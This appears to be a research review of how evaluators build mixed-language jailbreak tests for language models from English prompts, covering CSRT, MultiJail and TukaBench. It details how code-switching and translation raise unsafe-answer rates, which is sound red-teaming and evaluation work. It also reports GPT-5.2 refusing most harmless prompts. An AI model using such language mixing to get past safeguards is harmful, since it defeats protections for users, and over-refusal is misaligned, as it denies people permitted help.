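# Building mixed-language safety tests for AI models from English-only prompts

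## What a mixed-language safety test is, and the claim that English prompts are enough

A mixed-language safety test is a set of requests, each mixing two or more languages, that evaluators send to a language model to see whether it gives answers its developer trained it to withhold. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most safety tests contain only English requests, but people write to these models in many languages and often mix two in one sentence.

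Writing such a test by hand takes people who speak every language in it. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) reported that they instead had a model turn a single English request into a mixed-language one, without a human translator.

### How safety testing works

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns from web text in many languages. Later, in safety training, developers use worked examples and human feedback to teach it to refuse certain requests, such as one for help with a fraud. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, described a mismatch between these stages. The model learns many languages in pre-training, but developers do the safety training mostly in English. If that is right, a model could understand a question in Swahili well enough to answer it but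 fail to recognize that it should refuse.

Red-teaming means testing a model with requests meant to draw out behaviour its developer wants to prevent. A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user sends) that gets a model to answer a request its safety training taught it to refuse. Many jailbreaks put the request inside a story or role-play. A mixed-language test changes only the language, so if the model answers a request it should refuse, the change of language is the first explanation to consider. Evaluators make the other versions from a seed prompt, the original single-language version, which is nearly always in English.

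Somebody then has to read the answers, and 315 prompts sent to ten models give 3,150 of them. Researchers therefore hand most of the reading to a judge model, a language model that labels other models' answers. Yoo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two figures come out of the labels:

attack success rate = unsafe answers ÷ prompts sent

refusal rate = answers that decline the request ÷ prompts sent

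GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 26.03% on the mixed-language prompts of Yoo and colleagues, or about 82 unsafe answers to 315 prompts. A high rate means the model often answers unsafely, and this literature also treats it as a sign that the prompts are effective.

The two rates do not add up to 100%, because an answer can both refuse and comply, or do neither. Yoo and colleagues counted any answer containing a refusing phrase as a refusal. By that count, 19.7% of the answers from Llama 3 (8B), a small open model from Meta, refused but still delivered harmful content. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, use the term "deflection" for an answer that neither refuses nor complies, usually because the model misunderstood. For example, GPT-3.5 responded to one mixed prompt by translating a phrase from it into several languages. Deflections are common with mixed prompts. GPT-4o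 gave a relevant answer to 89% of the English prompts of Yoo and colleagues but only 67% of the mixed ones. So a refusal rate can fall a long way without the model becoming more dangerous.

### Code-switching in everyday speech

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence, and bilingual people do it routinely. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, describe it as the norm for millions of people on social media and messaging apps. They note that, strictly, code-switching is a change of language between sentences and code-mixing is a change within one. Writers often use the terms interchangeably, though, and the safety literature mostly calls both code-switching.

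*When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025), on Korean speakers practising English aloud with an AI system, contains the example "I'm trying to write a 자기소개서". The Korean word means the self-introduction letter that employers in Korea ask applicants for, and it has no neat English equivalent. The rest of the sentence is English, including its word order, verb endings and article. Linguists call English the matrix language here because it supplies the grammar, and Korean the embedded language because it contributes words. The idea goes back to Carol Myers-Scotton, and *The Decades Progress on Code-Switching Research in NLP* (2022) lists it among three grammatical constraints that researchers use to generate mixed text by computer.

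When speakers mix two languages, either one can supply the grammar. A Spanish–English bilingual might ask the harmless question "How do I bake bread at home without an oven?" as "How do I bake pan at home sin horno?", which is an English sentence with Spanish words inserted, or as "¿Cómo hago bread en casa without an oven?", which is built on Spanish grammar. Speakers also switch between clauses. *Measuring Entrainment in Spontaneous Code-switched Speech* (2023) includes "No tienes que pagar mucho porque you don't have the check", in which the Spanish half follows Spanish grammar and the English half follows English grammar.

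Test prompts can mix many more languages than this. "How do I bake 面包 a casa without lò nướng?" puts Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese into one short English question. I doubt bilingual people speak like this, but prompts in the dataset of Yoo and colleagues contain 7.83 languages on average.

### From translated prompts to mixed ones

Interest in mixing languages grew out of work on plain translation. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text available for training models, and sent them to GPT-4. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the safeguards failed for under 1% of the requests before translation and 79% after. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) puts the failure rate for high-resource languages below 15%.

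To get reliable translations, Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 English prompts into nine languages. Fifteen of the prompts came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's red-teaming collection. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into high-resource (above 1%: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), medium-resource (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and low-resource (below 0.1%: Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, with a target pass rate above 97%. The resulting dataset, MultiJail, is parallel text (the same sentence in several languages) and contains 2,835 hand translations.

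ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English prompts and GPT-4 to 0.95%. The averages rose to 4.34% for ChatGPT and 3.60% for GPT-4 in the high-resource languages, and to 14.92% and 10.16% in the three low-resource ones. Deng and colleagues had expected such a gap because safety training is mostly in English.

The next tests mixed languages within a single prompt. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2024) placed whole questions in different languages one after another, while Yoo and colleagues mixed languages within the sentence. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) puts both methods under the same heading. For each of 315 MultiJail prompts, Yoo and colleagues had GPT-4o combine all ten language versions into one, and they tested the results on ten models. Unsafe answers rose from 15.43% with the English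 prompts to 29.52% with the mixed ones for GPT-3.5, from 13.65% to 26.03% for GPT-4o, and from 18.13% to 43.17% for Mistral (7B), a small open model. Claude 3 Sonnet's rate rose only from 1.27% to 3.18%, and was higher on the plain Korean translations, at 13.40%.

The paper's main result is that mixing languages produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English. That is hard to reconcile with its own table, where the average success rate across the six listed models more than doubles, from 14.2% to 30.4%. Both figures show more successful attacks with mixing, but the 46.7% is best left out of any calculation.

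Comparisons of these numbers are also much more reliable within one paper than across papers. On MultiJail's English prompts, Deng and colleagues measured 0.63% unsafe answers from ChatGPT, while Yoo and colleagues measured 15.43% from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The model version, the judge and the judge's instructions all differed, and the published figures don't show which of these caused the gap.

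Later models have closed part of the gap. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) machine-translated MultiJail prompts into four African languages and tested the 47 best-translated prompts on seven commercial models. Only DeepSeek's model had a jailbreak rate above 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They describe translation alone as now mostly ineffective, and contrast their results with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 in Swahili.

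That contrast overstates the change. The 83.49% must come from the half of the 2023 experiment in which Deng and colleagues added a ready-made jailbreak instruction to each prompt. Without that instruction, the three low-resource languages averaged 14.92%, and Bengali was at 28.25%, so Swahili cannot have been higher than about 16.5%. Safeguards have probably improved, but from a starting rate much lower than 83%. The seven models are also an older generation as of October 2026, and Marx and Dunaiski tested translated prompts, so their results don't show how newer models respond to mixed-language ones.

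### What Yoo, Yang and Lee claimed

The mixed prompts described so far still depended on MultiJail's 2,835 hand translations, so Yoo and colleagues made a second set without them. For each prompt in this set, they had a model translate one English prompt into the other languages and mix the translations into a single prompt. These prompts drew fewer unsafe answers than those built on human translations, but more than plain English prompts did.

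They concluded from this that their method extends to "large-scale, monolingual red-teaming datasets without any human annotations or manual translations". In the abstract of the conference version, *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2025), they say more briefly that they generated the prompts "with monolingual data".

Yoo and colleagues use "monolingual data" to mean a single English prompt, which a model translates into nine other languages and then combines into a mixed-language prompt. In translation research, the term usually means a large collection of text in one language without translations, so a reader could wrongly assume that the method needs separate collections in English, Korean, Swahili and so on. Because the model produces the text in the other nine languages, the quality of the mixed prompts is limited by how well it writes languages such as Javanese and Bengali.

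"Large-scale" is also an extrapolation, because the second set started from the same 315 English prompts as the first, and Yoo and colleagues list the small number of prompts among their limitations. They showed that someone with a few hundred English prompts and no translators can produce mixed-language prompts that draw more unsafe answers than the English originals, on the six models they compared. People who build safety tests would like to conclude much more, and whether that is justified depends on three questions.

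Attack success rate only partly shows whether prompts translated by a model are as good as those that need human translators. A model's translation can soften or garble a request, and an answer that looks safe may then be a reply to a different question. Beating the English originals is also a less demanding test than matching the human translations.

The comparison of the two versions covers six models, all long since replaced: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 (8B), Qwen 1.5 (7B) and Mistral (7B). A test set is worth building if it still finds safety failures in the models people use now, preferably in languages beyond the ten in MultiJail.

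Yoo and colleagues write of "little cost" and no human costs, but they mean the cost of producing the prompts. Someone still has to check that each prompt means the same as the English one, run the models and score the answers.

Five works come up repeatedly on these questions, including CSRT, TukaBench and *Minionese*. CSRT, short for code-switching red-teaming, is both a method and a 315-prompt dataset, which Yoo and colleagues published in June 2024 and tried on ten models. TukaBench, a jailbreak benchmark by Akinode and colleagues from June 2026, has 986 prompts per language for seven African languages. For six of those languages, it includes prompts mixed with English that human annotators corrected. *Minionese*, released by Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra in July 2026, starts from 385 harmful English prompts, each with a harmless twin, and covers 18 languages and four kinds of rewording, including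 code-switching. It tests three open models.

The other two come from overlapping teams. In the surface-form study, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (August 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues put 370 harmful requests into five forms each, one of them a Chinese–English mix, and sent them to five models. In the component-swap study, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues translated either the instruction or the harmful content of 190 English prompts into Chinese or Spanish and compared how often four models refused. Both studies and Minionese used mixed prompts made from English by machine translation, so the English-only route is already common practice among researchers, whatever the answers to the three questions turn out to be.

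## Choosing the English prompts and translating them

Test builders usually take their English prompts from a few public collections rather than writing their own. Translating the prompts and mixing languages add no new requests, so the choice of collection determines which harms the test can cover. In the studies discussed here, most of the prompts come from HH-RLHF, AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

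### What the public English sets contain

Part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data for training helpful and harmless assistants, records conversations in which people tried to talk a model into harmful answers. Deng and colleagues took 300 of MultiJail's 315 seeds from those conversations. They picked harmful ones using the scores and topic tags that Anthropic supplies, left out ordinary question-and-answer pairs, and kept only the first sentence of each conversation. The prompts are therefore in words that people typed, but they lack context, since an opening sentence may only lead up to the harmful request.

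*CSRT* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) reuses all 315 seed prompts and their harm tags. A prompt can have several tags, and there are 452 tags in total. Of these, 183 are for violent crime and 111 for non-violent crime, which includes 6 for child abuse and 8 for self-harm. Eight prompts are too few to conclude much about self-harm, whatever languages they are in.

AdvBench and HarmBench contain written instructions rather than conversation. For the component-swap study, Zhou and colleagues sampled 300 harmful requests, 69 from AdvBench and 231 from HarmBench. The HarmBench requests fall into its seven categories: cybercrime (48), general illegal activity (48), copyright (45), misinformation (34), harassment (21), chemical and biological harms (20), and miscellaneous (15). The AdvBench requests form a single group. Zhou and colleagues kept HarmBench's categories because the labels inherited from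 an earlier study put most of the copyright requests under physical harm. Merging seed sets under one labelling scheme can cause this kind of mislabelling.

The mix of harms also changes between choosing the seeds and running the test. In the component-swap study, annotation and automatic checks cut the requests from 300 to 190, removing all 45 copyright requests and 17 of the 20 chemical and biological ones. It makes sense to recount the prompts in each category at the end.

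JailbreakBench is the smallest and most orderly of the four, with 100 harmful prompts in ten categories and 100 harmless ones. The harmless prompts help identify models that refuse too much, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. Akinode and colleagues, who built TukaBench on JailbreakBench, ran both sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 72 of the 100 harmless prompts in English, so its 1% attack success rate on the harmful English prompts may partly reflect a tendency to refuse too much.

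### Prompts already in the training data

All four collections are public, so developers can train on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that reproduce them. A model trained to refuse one sentence may not have learned to refuse the same request in other words, in which case its score on that sentence overstates its safety.

Yoo and colleagues thought Anthropic had probably trained Claude 3 on the seeds, since most of them come from Anthropic's own data. Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized version, gave far fewer unsafe answers than the other models they tested, and the small and large versions also had low rates. They did not test whether training on the seeds was the reason. A test would need new English prompts that ask for the same kinds of thing but have never been public. If Claude 3 gave unsafe answers to many more of those, that would support their suspicion.

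The other evidence is indirect. Anthropic certainly had the data. But when Akinode and colleagues tested three later Claude models on JailbreakBench, which isn't an Anthropic collection, the models also gave unsafe answers to only 1 or 2 of its 100 harmful English prompts. Good safety training in general would explain both results, but so would contamination in both cases, because JailbreakBench has been public since 2024.

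In a mixed-language test, contamination matters most for the comparison with English. If models have memorized the English seeds, the English compliance rate is too low. Part of the rise from English to mixed prompts would then come from unfamiliar wording, and an English paraphrase might produce it too. Contamination could also raise the English rate, because some web pages include a harmful answer alongside the prompt, and a model trained on such a page might be more likely to comply.

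### Prompts written for somewhere else

A request about an American bank or a British exam is easy to translate into Hausa, but few Hausa speakers would type it. To find out how much this affects results, Akinode and colleagues made two versions of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts. One is a literal translation that keeps the Western setting. For the other, two native speakers first rewrote the English prompts around African places and institutions. A harmless question such as "How do I renew a driving licence in Ohio?" might become one about Kano. Google Translate or, for Yorùbá, a language model then translated the rewritten prompts. Human editors corrected the translations and changed names again where necessary, for instance from a Nigerian city to a Kenyan one in the Swahili version.

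The adapted prompts also exist in English, so the effect of adaptation can be separated from the effect of language. The averages below come from Akinode and colleagues' figures for nine models. They leave out isiXhosa because one model has no results for it.

| | Unsafe answers, literal | Unsafe answers, adapted | Deflections, literal | Deflections, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
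| Six African languages | 15.3% | 20.5% | 9.8% | 19.6% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that tests made only by translation underestimate the risk in real use. The adapted prompts did draw more unsafe answers, but the increase was about 11 points in English and only 5 in the African languages. Most of the effect of adaptation therefore can't depend on the prompt being in an African language.

One explanation is that developers have done little safety training on harms set in African places, in any language. Another is that the rewritten prompts no longer match JailbreakBench's published text, which several models almost always refuse in English. Akinode and colleagues also point out that the originals contain few names, so the adapted versions are more detailed and aren't exactly equivalent. TukaBench has no version of the prompts rewritten around an equally specific Western setting, which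 would help to separate these explanations. If the English rate rose just as much with that version, African settings would explain little of the increase.

Adaptation also can't add harms that the original list lacks. Akinode and colleagues therefore had people in Nigeria write 343 new prompts without seeing JailbreakBench. Physical harm and fraud make up 59% of these, with scenarios such as mob violence and mobile-money scams. Only three prompts cover economic harm, so a locally written set can have gaps too. Unsafe rates on this set are not comparable with JailbreakBench's because Akinode and colleagues deliberately made it harder by removing prompts that GPT-5.2 refused too easily.

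### People, translation software or a language model

Once the English prompts are chosen, either software or people can translate them. Deng and colleagues first used Google Translate to put the 15 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report into 30 languages. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. For the full dataset, they used native speakers because they worried that poor translations would distort the results.

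They then checked whether switching to human translation mattered by also running ChatGPT on machine translations of the prompts. It gave unsafe answers to 11.15% of the machine-translated prompts and 10.19% of the human-translated ones. The gap, about 27 answers in 2,835, is small enough to be chance, so human translation had no visible advantage in drawing unsafe answers when each prompt was in one language.

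Marx and Dunaiski concluded the opposite, that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. They compared conversations that Google Translate produced in four African languages with conversations that native speakers corrected and carried on themselves. With the native speakers, the share of harmful outcomes rose by 20.0 percentage points in Afrikaans, 12.7 in isiZulu, 12.3 in isiXhosa and 1.0 in Swahili.

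The harmful rate rose by 15.3 points in English, although there was nothing to translate. The native speakers were also adapting their approach to the model's replies, which seems to account for most of the gain. Only Afrikaans gained more than English. Among the people working in isiZulu, the harmful rate ranged from 29% to 79%, so human translation is evidently not one fixed standard for judging machine translation.

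Translation software has the practical advantage that it doesn't refuse prompts. Zhou and colleagues used Google's translation service for every prompt in the component-swap study and had no translation failures in 3,355 prompts. They also wanted to trace each word back to its source, and a language model that translates and mixes languages may change other wording too. They translated phrases separately from the sentences around them, which could make the translations worse. To check, they translated the phrases and the whole sentences back into English and measured how closely each matched the original. They found no detectable difference between the two in Chinese or Spanish.

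Translation software does badly in some languages, however. Google Translate doesn't reliably keep the accent marks of Yorùbá, which distinguish one word from another. Akinode and colleagues therefore needed a language model for Yorùbá. Commercial models often refused to translate harmful prompts, so they used AfriqueQwen-8B, an open model adapted to African languages, and gave it five example translations first.

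How often language models refuse to translate harmful prompts is still unclear. Akinode and colleagues give no rate. In a side experiment of the component-swap study, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to translate 300 harmful requests into Chinese, and it refused once. The two findings are compatible because the models and languages differ. A test builder should expect the refusal rate to depend on the translator and record it.

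A high refusal rate would shrink the test and make it milder, since translators presumably refuse the most harmful requests most often. Translations that soften the request also make the test milder, and they are harder to spot than refusals.

### Using scores to find bad translations

Researchers can't read thousands of translations in languages they don't speak, so they use automatic scores to find the bad ones. Akinode and colleagues used SSA-COMET-QE, a program trained on African languages that rates each translation against the English source from 0 to 1. They marked scores below 0.50 as low, 0.50 to 0.64 as medium, and 0.65 or above as high. A different translation system redid the low-scoring translations. Two native speakers per language then corrected the translations, using the marks to decide where to focus.

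Marx and Dunaiski used scores to discard prompts. They had Google Translate turn each translation back into English, compared the result with the original on three measures of similarity, and kept a prompt only if it beat a threshold on all three:

threshold = average score for that language + one standard deviation

This rule discards most prompts however good the translations are, because only about one in six scores lies more than one standard deviation above the average if the scores follow a bell curve. Marx and Dunaiski kept 47 MultiJail prompts, 15% of the set. The threshold is also set separately for each language. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, a multi-turn prompt needed 0.98 in Afrikaans but only 0.93 in isiXhosa, so the "high-quality" isiXhosa prompts could be worse than rejected Afrikaans ones.

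Filtering like this probably favours plain prompts too. Slang and indirect wording are the hardest to translate into another language and back, so a filter that requires a close match is likely to remove them first. That weakens a safety test, because people who want harmful help don't always ask for it in plain, standard English. Akinode and colleagues avoid the problem by correcting the weak translations, but they need two editors for every language.

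### Human against model translation in CSRT

The claim that English prompts are enough rests on one experiment, in which Yoo and colleagues compared their two mixed-language sets on the same six models. GPT-4o made the first set from MultiJail's human translations. For the second, a model (probably GPT-4o again) also translated the prompts.

The table adds their results for the English-only prompts. Each cell gives percentages for the English prompts, the mixed prompts made from model translations, and the mixed prompts made from human translations, in that order. Comprehension is the share of answers that were relevant to the request, including relevant refusals.

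| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4 / 22.7 / 29.5 | 98.8 / 60.9 / 52.7 | 94.2 / 79.4 / 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 / 23.5 / 26.0 | 99.2 / 67.3 / 54.2 | 89.1 / 87.3 / 67.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 / 3.2 / 3.2 | 99.0 / 71.8 / 67.0 | 95.4 / 89.9 / 80.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3 / 31.8 / 33.6 | 96.5 / 48.0 / 45.1 | 97.2 / 84.3 / 78.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5 / 41.1 / 46.7 | 94.4 / 61.7 / 52.1 | 90.2 / 85.1 / 85.1 |
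| Mistral (7B) | 18.1 / 35.3 / 43.2 | 96.9 / 59.7 / 53.9 | 91.1 / 82.2 / 70.2 |
| Average | 14.2 / 26.2 / 30.4 | 97.5 / 61.6 / 54.2 | 92.8 / 84.7 / 74.4 |

On average, mixing languages raised the unsafe rate by 16.2 points with human translations and by 12.0 points with model translations, about three quarters as much. That share varies between models, from about half for GPT-3.5 to nearly all for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the whole increase was under two points.

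For any single model, the difference between the two translation routes is often too small to trust. With 315 prompts and a rate near 25%, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, and the routes differ by only 2.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama 3. The pattern across models is more convincing. Five of the six had a higher rate with human translations, and Claude 3 Sonnet's rates were equal. Both mixed-language sets had higher rates than the English prompts on every model.

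According to the comprehension column, models misunderstood the prompts from human translations much more often. A misunderstood prompt rarely produces a harmful answer. If we assume that every unsafe answer was relevant, the unsafe share of relevant answers is 15% in English, 31% with model translations and 41% with human translations. By this measure, model translation achieves only about 60% of the gain from human translation.

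Yoo and colleagues suppose that the difference comes from style, though they didn't test this. They suggest that a model translates into formal, direct words, which safety training catches easily, while human translators use slang and jargon that refer to the harm indirectly.

The other two columns fit this explanation. Clear, direct prompts should be easier to understand and to refuse, and with model translations comprehension was 10 points higher and the refusal rate 7 points higher. The higher refusal rate also counts against the alternative explanation that the model softened the requests as it translated them, since softer requests should draw fewer refusals.

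But the two sets differ in more than who translated them. Only the instruction for the automatic route included a rule about how the languages should alternate, and in that route the model translated and mixed the languages in one step. Either difference could change how readable the prompts are and so produce the same pattern even if slang played no part. GPT-4o's comprehension rose by 20 points with the model translations, more than any other model's. If GPT-4o wrote those translations, its own phrasing may have been easier for it to process.

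The comparison by Deng and colleagues also counts against the style explanation. If formal wording made harmful prompts easier to catch, their machine-translated prompts should have drawn fewer unsafe answers than the human-translated ones, but they drew slightly more. This doesn't refute the explanation, since Deng and colleagues didn't mix languages and tested an older model. Passing both sets of translations through the same mixing instruction would partly settle the question. Repeating the experiment with AdvBench seeds, which are already in plain written English, would also help. If the difference comes from human translators preserving slang, the two kinds of translation should give more similar results on those seeds.

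### Where the 46.7% may come from

The headline figure of 46.7% more successful attacks than in English doesn't follow from the averages above, which give increases of 114% for the prompts from human translations (30.4 ÷ 14.2) and 85% for those from model translations. A single result comes close: GPT-3.5 gave 47% more unsafe answers to the prompts from model translations than to the English ones. But the headline figure is for the prompts from human translations, where the smallest increase for any of the six models is 91%, for GPT-4o.

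Yoo and colleagues tested ten models but give exact English rates for only these six among them, so the remaining four might seem to explain the gap. They would have to behave very strangely. Adding up the six models' rates gives 85.2 for English and 182.3 for mixed prompts. Call the sums for the other four E and M. An overall increase of 46.7% then requires

(182.3 + M) ÷ (85.2 + E) = 1.467

If mixing didn't lower the unsafe rate of these four models, M is at least as large as E, and E must be at least 123. The four models would then have an average English rate of about 31%, while the highest among the six is 20.5%. The four are also larger versions of the open models in the table, and Yoo and colleagues found that larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the mixed prompts. The full ten-model data therefore almost certainly don't explain the figure.

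The 46.7% figure may come from an inverted division. Dividing the English average by the mixed average gives exactly 46.7%, which means that English prompts drew 46.7% as many unsafe answers as mixed ones, not that mixed prompts drew 46.7% more. This is a guess, and there are at least two other possible sources. The GPT-3.5 increase with model translations is 47.1% before rounding, and Qwen's unsafe rate on the prompts from human translations is 46.74%. Zhou and colleagues repeated the 46.7% figure in October 2026 when they described the earlier work.

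## Combining the languages in one prompt

Once a request exists in several languages, a person or a program has to merge the versions into one prompt. Researchers do this in very different ways, and their methods give different results even for a request as plain as "Write a letter to my sister". The mixed versions below are illustrations and don't come from any dataset.

### Whole sentences side by side

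The simplest way is to keep each sentence in one language and put several sentences in a row. Upadhayay and Behzadan's Sandwich Attack (2024) strings together five questions in different low-resource languages, some harmful and some not. A version with three sentences in better-known languages might be "¿Qué hora es en Lima? Schreib einen Brief an meine Schwester. Quelle est la capitale du Canada ?" The German sentence in the middle is the request under test. Yoo and colleagues built their own version to compare with CSRT, putting harmless questions before and after each request. They drew these questions at random from existing question sets in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

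Every sentence stays grammatical, so a native speaker can check each one as usual. The prompt is also easy to rebuild exactly if the builder records which extra questions went with which request. But besides the change in language, the prompt is several times as long as the English original, jumps between unrelated topics, and contains several questions instead of one. Any of these changes could cause an unsafe answer.

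### Rules for switching inside a sentence

Mixing two languages within a sentence brings a new problem, because their word orders may differ. Gupta and colleagues summarize two constraints on where bilingual speakers switch languages, both described by Shana Poplack in 1980. Under the equivalence constraint, speakers switch only at points where the word order of the two languages matches. Under the free morpheme constraint, they don't switch between the root of a word and an ending that can't stand alone, so they wouldn't say "escribing" for "writing".

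The English and Spanish versions of the example, "Write a letter to my sister" and "Escribe una carta a mi hermana", match word for word. A speaker can therefore switch anywhere, and "Write una carta to my hermana" satisfies the equivalence constraint. If we add "long", the word orders differ, because the adjective comes before the noun in English ("a long letter") and after it in Spanish ("una carta larga"). Switching between the adjective and the noun violates the word order of one language or the other, so the constraint excludes "a long carta".

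The matrix language frame, which Carol Myers-Scotton set out in *Duelling Languages* (1993), gives a different answer. If English supplies the grammar, Spanish can contribute a noun, so "a long carta" is acceptable. A program that generates mixed text will therefore produce different sentences depending on which theory it uses.

The theories matter more for languages that are less alike. Hindi puts the verb last, so the request is "Meri behen ko ek chitthi likho", literally "my sister to a letter write". Hindi grammar with English nouns gives "Meri sister ko ek letter likho", and English grammar with Hindi nouns gives "Write a chitthi to my behen". Both mix the same two languages in similar proportions, but their structures are quite different.

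To apply either theory, a program needs the sentence in both languages, a record of which words correspond, and a parser, which is software that works out a sentence's grammatical structure. It can then find the permitted switch points and write the mixed sentences. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier generators by what they need and how many language pairs they cover. Pratapa and colleagues' 2018 generator needed parallel text and parsing, covered one pair, and produced 31 million sentences. GLUECoS, a benchmark from 2020, used the same method for two pairs.

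The GCM toolkit, which Rizvi and colleagues released in 2021, implements both theories and also takes parallel text as input. According to Yoo and colleagues, it is mainly useful for Hindi–English.

This kind of generator lets the builder control precisely where the languages switch, and it should produce the same sentences again from the same inputs and settings. If the program matches a word to the wrong translation, the word can disappear from the mixed sentence or appear twice, and if the parser misreads the sentence, a switch lands in the wrong place. Language coverage is a bigger obstacle for safety tests, because the generator needs good parallel text and reliable word matching, and both are scarce for languages such as Javanese and Yorùbá. Linguists also framed the theories around two languages at a time, so they offer little guidance for a prompt that mixes eight.

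Winata and colleagues avoided the parser by turning the theories into instructions for a language model. They took 1,000 factual questions in English and produced four mixed versions of each question for each of 12 other languages. In the first version the model replaced words at random, and in the second it switched languages wherever that sounded natural. In the third it had to keep English grammar, and in the fourth the other language's grammar. The Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu versions also appear in Latin letters, because people who mix these languages with English often type that way.

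Native speakers rated a sample from 100 questions for naturalness and accuracy. They found the mixed text significantly more natural when the non-English language supplied the grammar, but the models answered more accurately when English supplied it. A safety test built on English grammar may therefore be easier for models to understand than what bilingual people write.

Using instructions instead of a parser lets the method work in any language the model writes well. But the model may not follow the instructions, so the builder can no longer guarantee that every switch obeys the rules.

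### Word by word in up to ten languages

CSRT also uses a language model, but with much looser instructions. Yoo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ten MultiJail versions of a request and asked for one sentence that mixes words from all ten languages. For the letter, the result might be "Write 一封 lettera cho 내 dada", with one word each from English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Swahili.

The instruction also defined code-switching as mixing that respects the grammar of every language involved. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that models produce better mixed text when given a formal definition than when told to act like a bilingual speaker. But a definition helps little when the same instruction asks for ten languages at once, because their grammars can conflict. For example, Korean puts "my" before the noun and Swahili puts it after, so "내 dada" ("my sister") breaks Swahili's rules.

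Yoo and colleagues argue that "the inherent incompleteness of code-switching" reduces any concern about naturalness or quality. That is difficult to accept if, as Gupta and colleagues say, switching inside a sentence is not arbitrary. People who mix languages follow rules, and a ten-language sentence breaks most of them. CSRT can still be useful as a safety test, since someone trying to get around a safeguard doesn't need to sound natural, but its results are weak evidence of how models treat ordinary bilingual users.

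The builder chooses which languages GPT-4o works with. In a side experiment, Yoo and colleagues gave it every possible set of two, four, six, eight or ten languages, for a total of 511 sets and 160,965 prompts. GPT-4o determines everything else, including the language of each word, so the most revealing word of a request could be in English in one prompt and in Bengali in the next.

The published samples contain several accidental changes. One repeats the word for "you" in Chinese and Vietnamese and the word for "can" in Arabic and Thai. It also omits an adjective from the English request. Other samples label ordinary Indonesian words, such as "yang" and "dan", as Javanese. Either the translator or GPT-4o could have introduced these Indonesian words.

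Parallel translations can also be inconsistent before they are mixed. Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese normally use different words for an older and a younger sister, so each translator of the letter request has to choose one even though the English doesn't specify her age. A sentence that combines their translations may include details that aren't in the original.

For the version that starts from English alone, Yoo and colleagues added the rule that no two words should be in the same language. With ten languages, this is impossible for any request longer than ten words, so the model has to relax the rule. The instruction doesn't specify how, so different models would probably do it differently.

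Yoo and colleagues published their 315 prompts, so anyone can send the same ones to a new model. Rerunning the procedure may not reproduce them, because a different model, or a later version of the same one, will choose other words and languages, and companies eventually withdraw old versions. A builder who wants repeatable results should therefore keep the finished prompts and record the exact model that wrote them.

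### Replacing part of an English sentence

A builder who wants more control can translate only part of each English sentence. Zhou and colleagues did a simple version of this in their surface-form study. They used a program that found the noun phrases in each English request and had some of them translated into Chinese, following an alternating pattern. The grammar stayed English throughout, as in the matrix language frame, but the number of translated phrases and their roles in the sentence varied between requests.

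The component-swap study uses pieces chosen by meaning. Every request has an instruction, which is what the assistant should produce, and a content part, which is what the product should be about. In the example, "Write a letter" is the instruction, "my sister" can serve as the content, and "to" belongs to the frame.

Three language models marked the instruction and the content in each request by copying them out. A program then checked that each copied piece appeared word for word in the original, so the models could select text but not add any. None of the three refused to mark a harmful request. Zhou and colleagues accepted a piece when at least two models chose the same start and end, which happened for both pieces in 245 of 300 harmful requests. They also tried a rule-based program, but it matched the models' selection for only 65% of the instructions and 35% of the contents.

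Next, a program replaced each piece with a placeholder, sent the pieces separately to Google's translation service, and put the results back into the English sentence. Each piece could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine versions of every request. They include:

- "Escribe una carta to my sister", with the instruction in Spanish;
- "Write a letter to mi hermana", with the content in Spanish;
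- "Escribe una carta to 我妹妹", with the two pieces in different languages and English still present in "to".

Zhou and colleagues cared most about comparing versions like the first two, which both have exactly one translated piece and use the same language.

Some requests end with a qualifier, such as "before Friday" in "Write a letter to my sister before Friday". In the pilot, the qualifier was in the same language as the content, so translating the content changed two pieces of these requests, while translating the instruction changed one. The comparison was balanced for only 71 of 137 requests, so in the full study the qualifier always stays in English.

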